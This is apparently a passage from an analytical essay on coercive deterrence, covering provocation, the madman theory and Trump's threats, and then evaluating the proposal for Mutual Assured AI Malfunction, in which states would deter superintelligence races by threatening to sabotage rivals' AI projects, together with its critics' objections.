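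An attack might have this effect simply because it reveals that China is more hostile than people had thought. To rule this out, Dafoe and colleagues told two other groups that a Chinese plane had repeatedly flown dangerously close to an American one. In one version the planes narrowly missed each other, and in the other they collided and the American pilot died. Readers of both versions drew similar conclusions about China's intentions, but support for force was 46 per cent after the near miss and 58 per cent after the collision. A fifth group read about an American pilot who had crashed in a storm, and this did not make them more determined, so people were not just trying to justify a loss. Those who read about the attack or the collision cared more about punishing China and honouring the dead pilot.

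This is good evidence that coercive harm can make the public more willing to fight, but weaker evidence about threats, because the experiment tested reactions to incidents rather than to warnings. The volunteers also risked nothing themselves. Leaders may react more calmly than the public, but Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from elites and the general public and found that political scientists tend to exaggerate how much the two groups differ.

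Provocation lowers S in the threshold formula, as sanctions can with Hymans's oppositional nationalists. Suppose a deterrer raises L from 60 to 80 for the target in the running example. If S stays at 0, the threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.33. But if the threat is so public and insulting that S drops to −15, the threshold rises to 55/120, or 0.46, and the deterrer would have done better to make no threat. If a quieter threat lowers S only to −3, the threshold still falls to 0.36.

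Dafoe and colleagues' review of historical cases suggests that coercive acts provoke more anger when they are explicit, public, disrespectful and deliberate, and when nobody apologises. In the 1790s French officials demanded bribes from American diplomats, and Americans responded with calls for a stronger military and the slogan "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute". Following the advice to be explicit about red lines can therefore anger the target. A deterrer can reduce this risk by giving the target the exact terms in private and saying less in public. Dafoe and colleagues think provocation may explain why governments often make demands privately at first, and seldom make them explicit in public.

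Limited experimental evidence suggests that people find private threats about as believable as public ones, even though private threats are easier to abandon. Threats seem to be less believable when leaders justify them by the need to protect a reputation. Explaining what harm the forbidden act would do is probably better, and it also gives the target a reason other than fear to stop.

The target can hold back more easily if doing so isn't humiliating. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American plane and killed the pilot. Kennedy resisted his commanders' pressure to strike back and offered a deal, which included a public pledge not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev could then present the withdrawal of his missiles as something he had agreed to in exchange for Cuba's safety. A deterrer should also give the target time to answer. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer found,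 partly from an experiment on time pressure, that people are more likely to favour diplomacy over retaliation when they think carefully than when they rely on intuition. If an ultimatum expires within hours, the target may answer in anger.

### The case for seeming mad

The advice so far assumes that a deterrer wants to look reliable. According to the "madman theory", a deterrer can sometimes gain by looking unhinged. The theory is meant to solve the problem that nobody expects a sane leader to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, so the target of such a threat puts p at zero and even an enormous L has no effect.

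Ellsberg proposed a solution in a 1959 lecture, *The Political Uses of Madness*. McManus, in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, explains that Ellsberg had two kinds of madness in mind. A leader might be unpredictable, so that opponents thought him "at least 1% likely to do anything", or he might be perfectly consistent but indifferent to the costs of war. A 1 per cent chance of punishment would stop the target in the running example if it stood to lose more than 3,960, and a nuclear war would cost most governments far more than 99 times what they hoped to gain. A leader therefore doesn't have to seem very mad. Schelling likewise thought that a reputation for being rational and self-controlled could be a handicap. (Ellsberg later said that the lecture was a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, and that he had not meant it as advice.)

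Nixon called this the "madman theory". He told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he was obsessed with communism and that nobody could restrain him when he was angry. He predicted that Ho Chi Minh would be "in Paris in two days begging for peace". The 1995 Strategic Command paper recommended a milder version, in which adversaries would think the United States might become "irrational and vindictive" if they attacked its vital interests.

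This milder version is the most convincing because an adversary has to believe only that Americans would want revenge after an attack, even if revenge no longer served any purpose. Dafoe and colleagues' experiment makes that easy to believe, since the death of one imaginary pilot raised support for force by 24 percentage points.

### Four kinds of madness

McManus argues that scholars have confused kinds of perceived madness that have different effects. A leader may seem to calculate rationally but want extreme things, or may seem to act on impulse without weighing the consequences. Either trait may be limited to a particular issue or provocation, or may be part of the leader's character. McManus predicts how each combination affects a leader's ability to coerce others and illustrates each with a case.

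| How opponents see the leader | Case | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme aims on one issue | Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938 | Helpful |
| Impulsive when provoked | Khrushchev over Berlin | Possibly helpful |
| Extreme aims on everything | Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush | Harmful |
| Impulsive at any time | Qaddafi against Reagan | Harmful |

In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, called Hitler "half mad" that month but told his cabinet after meeting him that he showed "no signs of insanity". McManus argues that British officials believed, or at least hoped, that Hitler's extreme aims were limited to uniting Germans. If so, they could give him the Sudetenland and expect peace. Six months later Hitler occupied Czech lands that were not German, and Britain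 promised to defend Poland. The British still feared him as much as before, but they no longer expected concessions to satisfy him.

A leader who is impulsive only when provoked gives opponents a reason to avoid provoking him. McManus expects this to deter less well than extreme aims, because opponents can't be sure he will react and the bolder ones may take the chance. Khrushchev's threats over Berlin suggest that the effect can be weak. Seitz and Talmadge point out that Nixon, then vice-president, was impressed by the threats but judged them a bluff, and the Americans stayed in West Berlin.

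The four cases illustrate the distinctions but can't prove them. McManus chose the leaders because they fitted the categories, and admits that other factors also affected how each crisis ended. In particular, the United States was far stronger than Libya or Iraq, so Qaddafi and Saddam would have struggled to coerce it even with spotless reputations.

### What larger studies found

McManus tested the madman theory across many countries in *Crazy like a Fox?* (2021), using news reports to measure how far leaders had a reputation for madness. Leaders with that reputation were worse at general deterrence, which means keeping others from challenging them in the first place. Once a crisis had begun, the reputation sometimes hurt and sometimes helped, depending on the circumstances. Leaders who keep getting into disputes may also be more likely to be described as mad in the news, so part of the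 association could come from disputes creating the reputation. Still, the finding on general deterrence is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the strategy to prevent a race, because the aim is to prevent the first dangerous step.

*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) is more favourable to the madman theory. Across five survey experiments, Schwartz found that perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries. It also hurt the leader significantly at home, which could cancel the gains. According to an article about Trump in Responsible Statecraft, the public tends to disapprove of a leader who seems mad, and foreign governments have less reason to give in to a leader who is losing support. A dictator might worry less about this than an elected president. The same problem could arise for a company head whose board or employees can remove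 him.

These results are compatible. Schwartz's experiments tested whether seeming mad can help a leader in a particular dispute, while McManus's data also include opponents' decisions to start disputes. An opponent might give in to a leader who seems mad and still prepare to fight him later.

### Threats need promises

The main difficulty is that a reckless deterrer's threats are easier to believe but its promises are harder to believe. Let p be the chance that the deterrer strikes if the target goes ahead, and c the chance that it strikes even if the target holds back. In the running example, going ahead is worth 40 − 100p, because a strike turns a gain of 40 into a loss of 60. If a strike would also cost the target 100 when it holds back, holding back is worth −100c. The target therefore holds back only when

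p − c > 0.40

| How the target sees the deterrer | p | c | Gap | What the target does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and cautious | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | Goes ahead |
| Fierce about this one issue | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | Holds back |
| Erratic about everything | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Goes ahead |

An erratic deterrer makes the most frightening threats but has no more influence than a cautious one. Its target might attack first because it expects trouble whether or not it complies. CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a summary of a research talk based on a survey and experiments, describes the same trade-off and adds that promises of peace lose the most credibility when a leader has a very strong reputation for madness.

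Powerful deterrers face a version of this problem even if they are sane. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power makes threats more credible but assurances less so, and supports this with a survey experiment in which Americans responded to a hypothetical dispute with China. It concludes that powerful states need a reputation for restraint. A superpower that acts erratically adds to the fear its strength already causes, while a weak country may have more to gain from acting erratically.

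### Trump's threats

The debate revived with President Trump's return to office. In January, Latham (2026) described on-and-off tariffs and military threats that Trump later withdrew, and wrote that the White House seemed to regard unpredictability as an asset. James Boys, who has written a book on the madman theory, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) that the approach has produced results, including a replacement for the North American trade agreement, new trade deals with Japan and South Korea, and higher military spending by NATO allies. According to the article in Responsible Statecraft, the European Union, Vietnam and Israel also offered to lower trade barriers in return for relief from Trump's tariffs.

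Seitz and Talmadge attribute such concessions mainly to the size of the American economy. In their view, Trump showed that he cares about costs when he retreated from his most extreme tariffs after markets fell in April 2025. They also doubt that his targets know what he wants. He has justified his tariffs on Canada by its military spending, fentanyl smuggling and unfair trade, and he reopened a trade agreement he had negotiated himself. Nobody can observe what a steadier president would have got with the same economic power, so the concessions are poor evidence that the madness helped. The argument about Canada is stronger because it doesn't depend on that comparison. A government that can't tell which concession would end the pressure has little reason to make one.

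Iran is a harder test of the theory because two rounds of attacks had given its leaders good reason to believe American threats. In August 2026, Boys described repeated announcements that peace was near, followed by more fighting, and asked how an opponent who thought a leader mad could expect negotiations with him to work. The two governments still had no final agreement in early December.

This is what the formula predicts when p and c are both high. But Iran would have had reason to distrust Trump even if he had seemed perfectly calm, because he had already abandoned one nuclear agreement. More bombing might raise p a little further. To lower c, the United States would have to offer a promise that both this president and the next would lose a lot by breaking.

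## Testing a proposal: sabotage threats against superintelligence projects

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to restrain the race to superintelligence. They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, or could lose control of it and endanger them all. Rivals would therefore sabotage the state's project before it succeeded, and a government that expects this should not try. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate.

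Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM already describes the position of the United States and China, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt. They recommend making this position safer by telling rivals which projects would provoke an attack, agreeing on inspections, and responding in steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. The responses could also extend to targets unrelated to AI.

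The idea of bombing a data centre was not new. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on advanced AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. But MIRI doubts that MAIM would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, tests it against seven conditions for deterrence:

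1. The target can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the line clearly.
4. The target believes that the deterrer is able to carry out the threat.
5. The target believes that the deterrer is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target could gain.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

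### Drawing and watching the line

Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human researchers and design their own successors. Abecassis objects that this line comes very late. Some people expect a recursion to move too fast for anyone to respond. Laboratories also hand research over to AI gradually, so a government can always say that its latest small step didn't cross the line. An earlier line, drawn around the abilities that make a recursion possible, would cover a lot of ordinary work, because a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too.

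Monitoring is harder still, because developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government knows less than they do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to lead states to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, since without inspections nobody knows when to carry out the threat. A deterrer could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be blackmail, which states have reason to resist. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, also argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge.

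Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. If the line is too late, governments could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier one. The line also doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

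The reply about earlier lines is good, but it depends on getting the inspections. The power grid is a weaker example, because perhaps nobody wanted to attack it. Everyone would also notice a national blackout, whereas a laboratory could automate its research without any outward sign. A vague line also does little to restrain an optimist.

### Whether sabotage would work, and who would dare

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. Developers who notice a problem can return to an earlier version of their model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects without stopping them. Those games are a small sample, and the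 players had to guess how effective sabotage would be.

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a similar objection in an earlier critique. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, that most laboratories have lax security, and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. The two sides may partly have different tasks in mind, since stopping one leading project is easier than disabling a country's whole AI industry. But a country that keeps the rest of its industry can restart the project.

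The deterrer also has to be willing to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Most people also regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They see a bid for dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence against it.

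Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because the risk of losing the project is itself a deterrent. Anonymity would make sabotage less dangerous for the attacker, and so make the threat more believable. But they also want states to use early, limited attacks to warn the target that it has crossed a line. The target won't get that warning if it blames the breakdown on a technical fault or the wrong country.

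Mazarr's deepest objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War standoff lasted because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, while MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear programme. Five months after they wrote this, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, so the comparison suggests a series of attacks more than a stable standoff.

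### A threat no worse than holding back

The RAND critique also argues that a state that halts its own AI project loses much the same thing as one whose rival destroys it. The threshold formula shows how damaging this is. Suppose a state values success at 40 and expects to be 30 worse off if it holds back while its rivals continue. If sabotage would leave it in exactly that position, S is −30 and L is 30, and the threshold is

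(40 + 30) / (40 + 30) = 1

Even a 99 per cent chance of sabotage would not deter this state, because it has nothing to lose by trying.

A real project would also waste money. If this adds 10 to the state's loss, L is 40 and the threshold falls to 70/80, or 0.875. Suppose each act of sabotage has an even chance of stopping the project. Two independent attempts would stop it 75 per cent of the time, and a third would raise that to 87.5 per cent, which only equals the threshold.

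Abecassis concludes that MAIM would have to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. The formula offers another way out. If inspections convinced the state that its rivals would hold back too, S might rise from −30 to 0, and the threshold would fall to 40/80, or 0.50. Two attempts would then be more than enough. (This assumes that the rivals would start again if the state broke the agreement, so L stays at 40.)

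Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state that races anyway. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, and might choose less risky methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. If it refused to negotiate and kept fortifying its data centres, its rivals would know that it was belligerent. The first two benefits are plausible, but they come from slowing and steering the state rather than deterring it. The third is doubtful because a frightened state would also fortify its data centres. Mazarr recommends that the United States fortify its own to make a war less likely.

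### When leaders think survival is at stake

A government thinking of sabotaging a rival's project has to decide how sure it must be of the danger before it attacks. Let q be the chance that the project would give the rival dominance, an outcome the government values at −100. Suppose sabotage succeeds half the time and, whether or not it succeeds, provokes retaliation valued at −20. The expected value of waiting is then −100q and that of attacking is −20 − 50q, so attacking is better when q is above 0.40.

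If the government's leaders think domination would end their state, they may count it as a loss of 1,000. Attacking is then better when q is above 0.04. Very little evidence would be enough to favour an attack, and the evidence is likely to be poor. Suppose intelligence agencies raise the alarm over 90 per cent of real bids for dominance, but also over 10 per cent of ordinary projects.

| Leaders' estimate of q before the alarm | After the alarm | Attack if domination costs 100? | Attack if it costs 1,000? |
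|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 8 per cent | No | Yes |
| 5 per cent | 32 per cent | No | Yes |
| 20 per cent | 69 per cent | Yes | Yes |

In the last column, leaders who start at 5 or 20 per cent would attack without waiting for an alarm. This is the worst-case thinking that Abecassis fears, and even rational leaders could engage in it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

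The same arithmetic can make restraint the better choice. If leaders think an attack would probably start a nuclear war, and they rate its harm at 500 and the harm of domination at 1,000, attacking isn't worthwhile for any q below 1. Much of the dispute between Hendrycks and his critics is about which catastrophe leaders would fear more. Nobody has observed a government making this choice, and it may also depend on whether the leaders have recently been reading about AI or about nuclear war.

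Leaders of the state building the AI may also feel that its survival is at stake. Like Japan's leaders in 1941, they could decide that waiting means ruin and accept terrible odds. Abecassis suggests that risk-averse leaders might instead give up a project they expect to lose, even if the average payoff favours going ahead. But he doubts that either the United States or China would accept being second, and prospect theory predicts that leaders who feel behind will gamble. Fear of losing control of the technology may not restrain them either if they expect their rival to go ahead regardless, as in Tan's model of a shared disaster.

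Some experts reject the premise that superintelligence would bring dominance. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of AI hype. Wildeford and Delaney note that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could probably steal a leading model. They also think other countries could protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one, and that governments can't stake their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong. Deterrence depends on which of these views the leaders believe.

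### Firms that the government may not control

A threat of sabotage is addressed to a government, but in the United States private firms do most of the work. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading firms are planning for a recursion. A president could fully believe the threat and still lack the legal power to stop a laboratory, or learn too late that it had begun one. Abecassis adds that the government may choose not to interfere, for fear of spoiling its best chance to win.

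A foreign rival would struggle to tell whether a government can't stop a firm or won't. If the rival treats the firm's project as national policy, it may attack a country whose leaders wanted to comply. Amodei wants Congress to create a power to block risky training. He proposed it as domestic regulation, but it would also reduce this danger, because a government with that power could make a promise to a rival and keep it.

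### If one side discounts the danger and the other exaggerates it

Governments also disagree about how near superintelligence is. Mazarr expects it to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, so no single moment will give one country absolute power. He thinks neither Washington nor Beijing currently sees a decisive moment approaching. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by former White House official Jacob Stokes, similarly finds that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks) is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

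Suppose one country is building an advanced system and a rival is watching. Each assumes the other sees the same danger it does. The rival attacks if it thinks the danger is high, and the builder stops if it expects an attack.

| Builder's view of the danger | Rival's view | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The builder expects an attack and stops |
| Low | Low | The builder goes ahead and nobody attacks |
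| Low | High | The builder goes ahead and the rival attacks |
| High | Low | The builder stops, fearing an attack that would not have come |

MAIM works as intended only in the first row. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise argue in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM can work only if the key people already believe in it. In the last row, peace lasts only until the builder finds out that the rival isn't worried. The builder can then race unopposed.

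The mistake in the third row is the most dangerous, and it is easy to make. The builder's engineers know how often their system fails, while the rival's analysts have rumours, satellite pictures and the company's own advertising. The builder will then see an attack on its data centres as unprovoked and may retaliate heavily. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that analysts in both countries already understand the stakes. Even if they do, a president who doesn't share their view can still be surprised. If both governments come to see the danger as high, they are unlikely to do so at the same time.

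### Threats to buy time for cooperation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence could help if it gives governments time to cooperate on safety research, agree on rules for dangerous projects and learn how to verify compliance. The delay would be temporary, because a threat can slow work on the largest systems but can't undo improvements in algorithms and chips, which will eventually make huge data centres less necessary.

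Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the race as a simple game. Advocates of racing think each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing is riskier, and winning less valuable, than those advocates believe. In their final version, each country gets 5 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A country should then race if it expects its rival to race, and hold back if it expects its rival to hold back. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, so that threshold is just an illustration. The game still shows why a credible inspection could be worth more than a bigger threat, since it could assure a country that its rival is holding back.

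Hendrycks and Khoja remain undecided about deterrence itself. If data centres become resistant to cyberattack, missiles may be the only threat left. Countries that expect to fight over AI might also build systems designed to overpower an enemy, which could be harder to control. They are more confident that threats lead to cooperation. They argue that wary rivals won't accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it, and that governments won't hurry to build inspection systems without a strong reason.

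That argument is persuasive about the need for enforcement, since a treaty without it would require a lot of trust. The order of events is less persuasive, because a country that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its projects, which makes them harder to inspect. The threat is more likely to lead to inspections if the country making it offers to open its own laboratories at the same time.

### The argument over Stokes's report

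Stokes's report brought the debate to a much larger audience in September 2026. It considers what the United States and China might do at four stages, from neither having AGI to both having it. It recommends that officials use a scenario exercise to determine when and how Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the report's suggestion that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. At an online event Stokes said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes on data centres.

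This falls well short of recommending an attack. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes's report describes strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. The report also calls for diplomatic channels with China on AI, which the two countries' leaders discussed in Beijing in May. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, which weakens the case for strikes to prevent it.

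Later accounts left out much of this. Wilkins summarised the idea as bombing China's data centres "to smithereens". The Chinese site China.com ran the story under the headline *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), or "'Reckless in the extreme': US think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres". A Chinese official who saw only the headline could mistake a planning exercise for a policy. Stokes was writing to inform American policymakers, not to signal to China, but a deterrer has little control over who reads such proposals.

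The exercise is a good idea if it tests the case against intervening as seriously as the case for it. It could show that no realistic intelligence would justify a strike, or that the president would have only days to decide. It would be even more useful if some players did not know how close the other side was to superintelligence, because the scheme is weakest under that uncertainty.

Stokes's recommendation also differs from MAIM, under which the United States would accept that China may sabotage American projects on the same grounds. Preparing to stop China while continuing to race threatens Beijing without promising American restraint in return. Chinese leaders would have little reason to hold back if they expected the United States to go ahead without them.

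### Making the scheme less dependent on rational targets

Abecassis proposes drawing the red line earlier, at things outsiders can count, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A government wouldn't have to guess how capable a rival's model was, and both sides would have longer to correct a mistake. But the earlier line would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI. An attack over a half-built data centre would also be hard to justify, so early breaches need milder penalties, such as cutting off the supply of chips. As algorithms improve, the limit on computing power would have to fall.

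The other changes address particular errors that leaders are likely to make.

| Error | Change | Cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Treating every alarm as real | Require a second, independent source and an inspection before any attack | Loses time if the alarm is real |
| Assuming the rival will race anyway | Open laboratories on both sides to inspectors | Risks revealing secrets |
| Thinking that second place means ruin | Share the benefits, and protect nuclear forces and power grids | The leader may break its promise |
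| Mistaking a firm's project for national policy | Give governments the power to stop training, and tell rivals when they use it | Firms and legislators may resist |

In the earlier example, waiting for two independent sources to agree would cut a government's false alarms from 10 to 1 per cent of ordinary projects. The share of real bids it detected would also fall, from 90 to 81 per cent. That is a reasonable trade if the line is early enough for the government to have another chance to detect a project it missed.

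Making second place less frightening may matter most. If a government counts domination as a loss of 1,000, it attacks when it sees a 4 per cent chance of being dominated, but if it counts the loss as 100, it waits until the chance reaches 40 per cent. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM aims to reduce this fear. He proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up with the leading technology, and protect their societies against attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict without disrupting American progress.

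Resilience conflicts with MAIM over data centres, which Mazarr would harden and disperse but which must stay vulnerable for MAIM to work. A compromise would be to protect the things a country needs to survive, such as its nuclear forces, electricity and hospitals, while keeping the largest training centres few, visible and open to inspection. A government could then survive being wrong about a rival's project for a few months, and would have less reason to bomb it on a guess.

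The promise not to attack that Mazarr proposes does nothing about a country that really is about to lose control of a superintelligence. Governments could limit the promise to projects that stay below the agreed line and admit inspectors. They could still sabotage other projects, and a builder that complied would lose its protection if it crossed the line.
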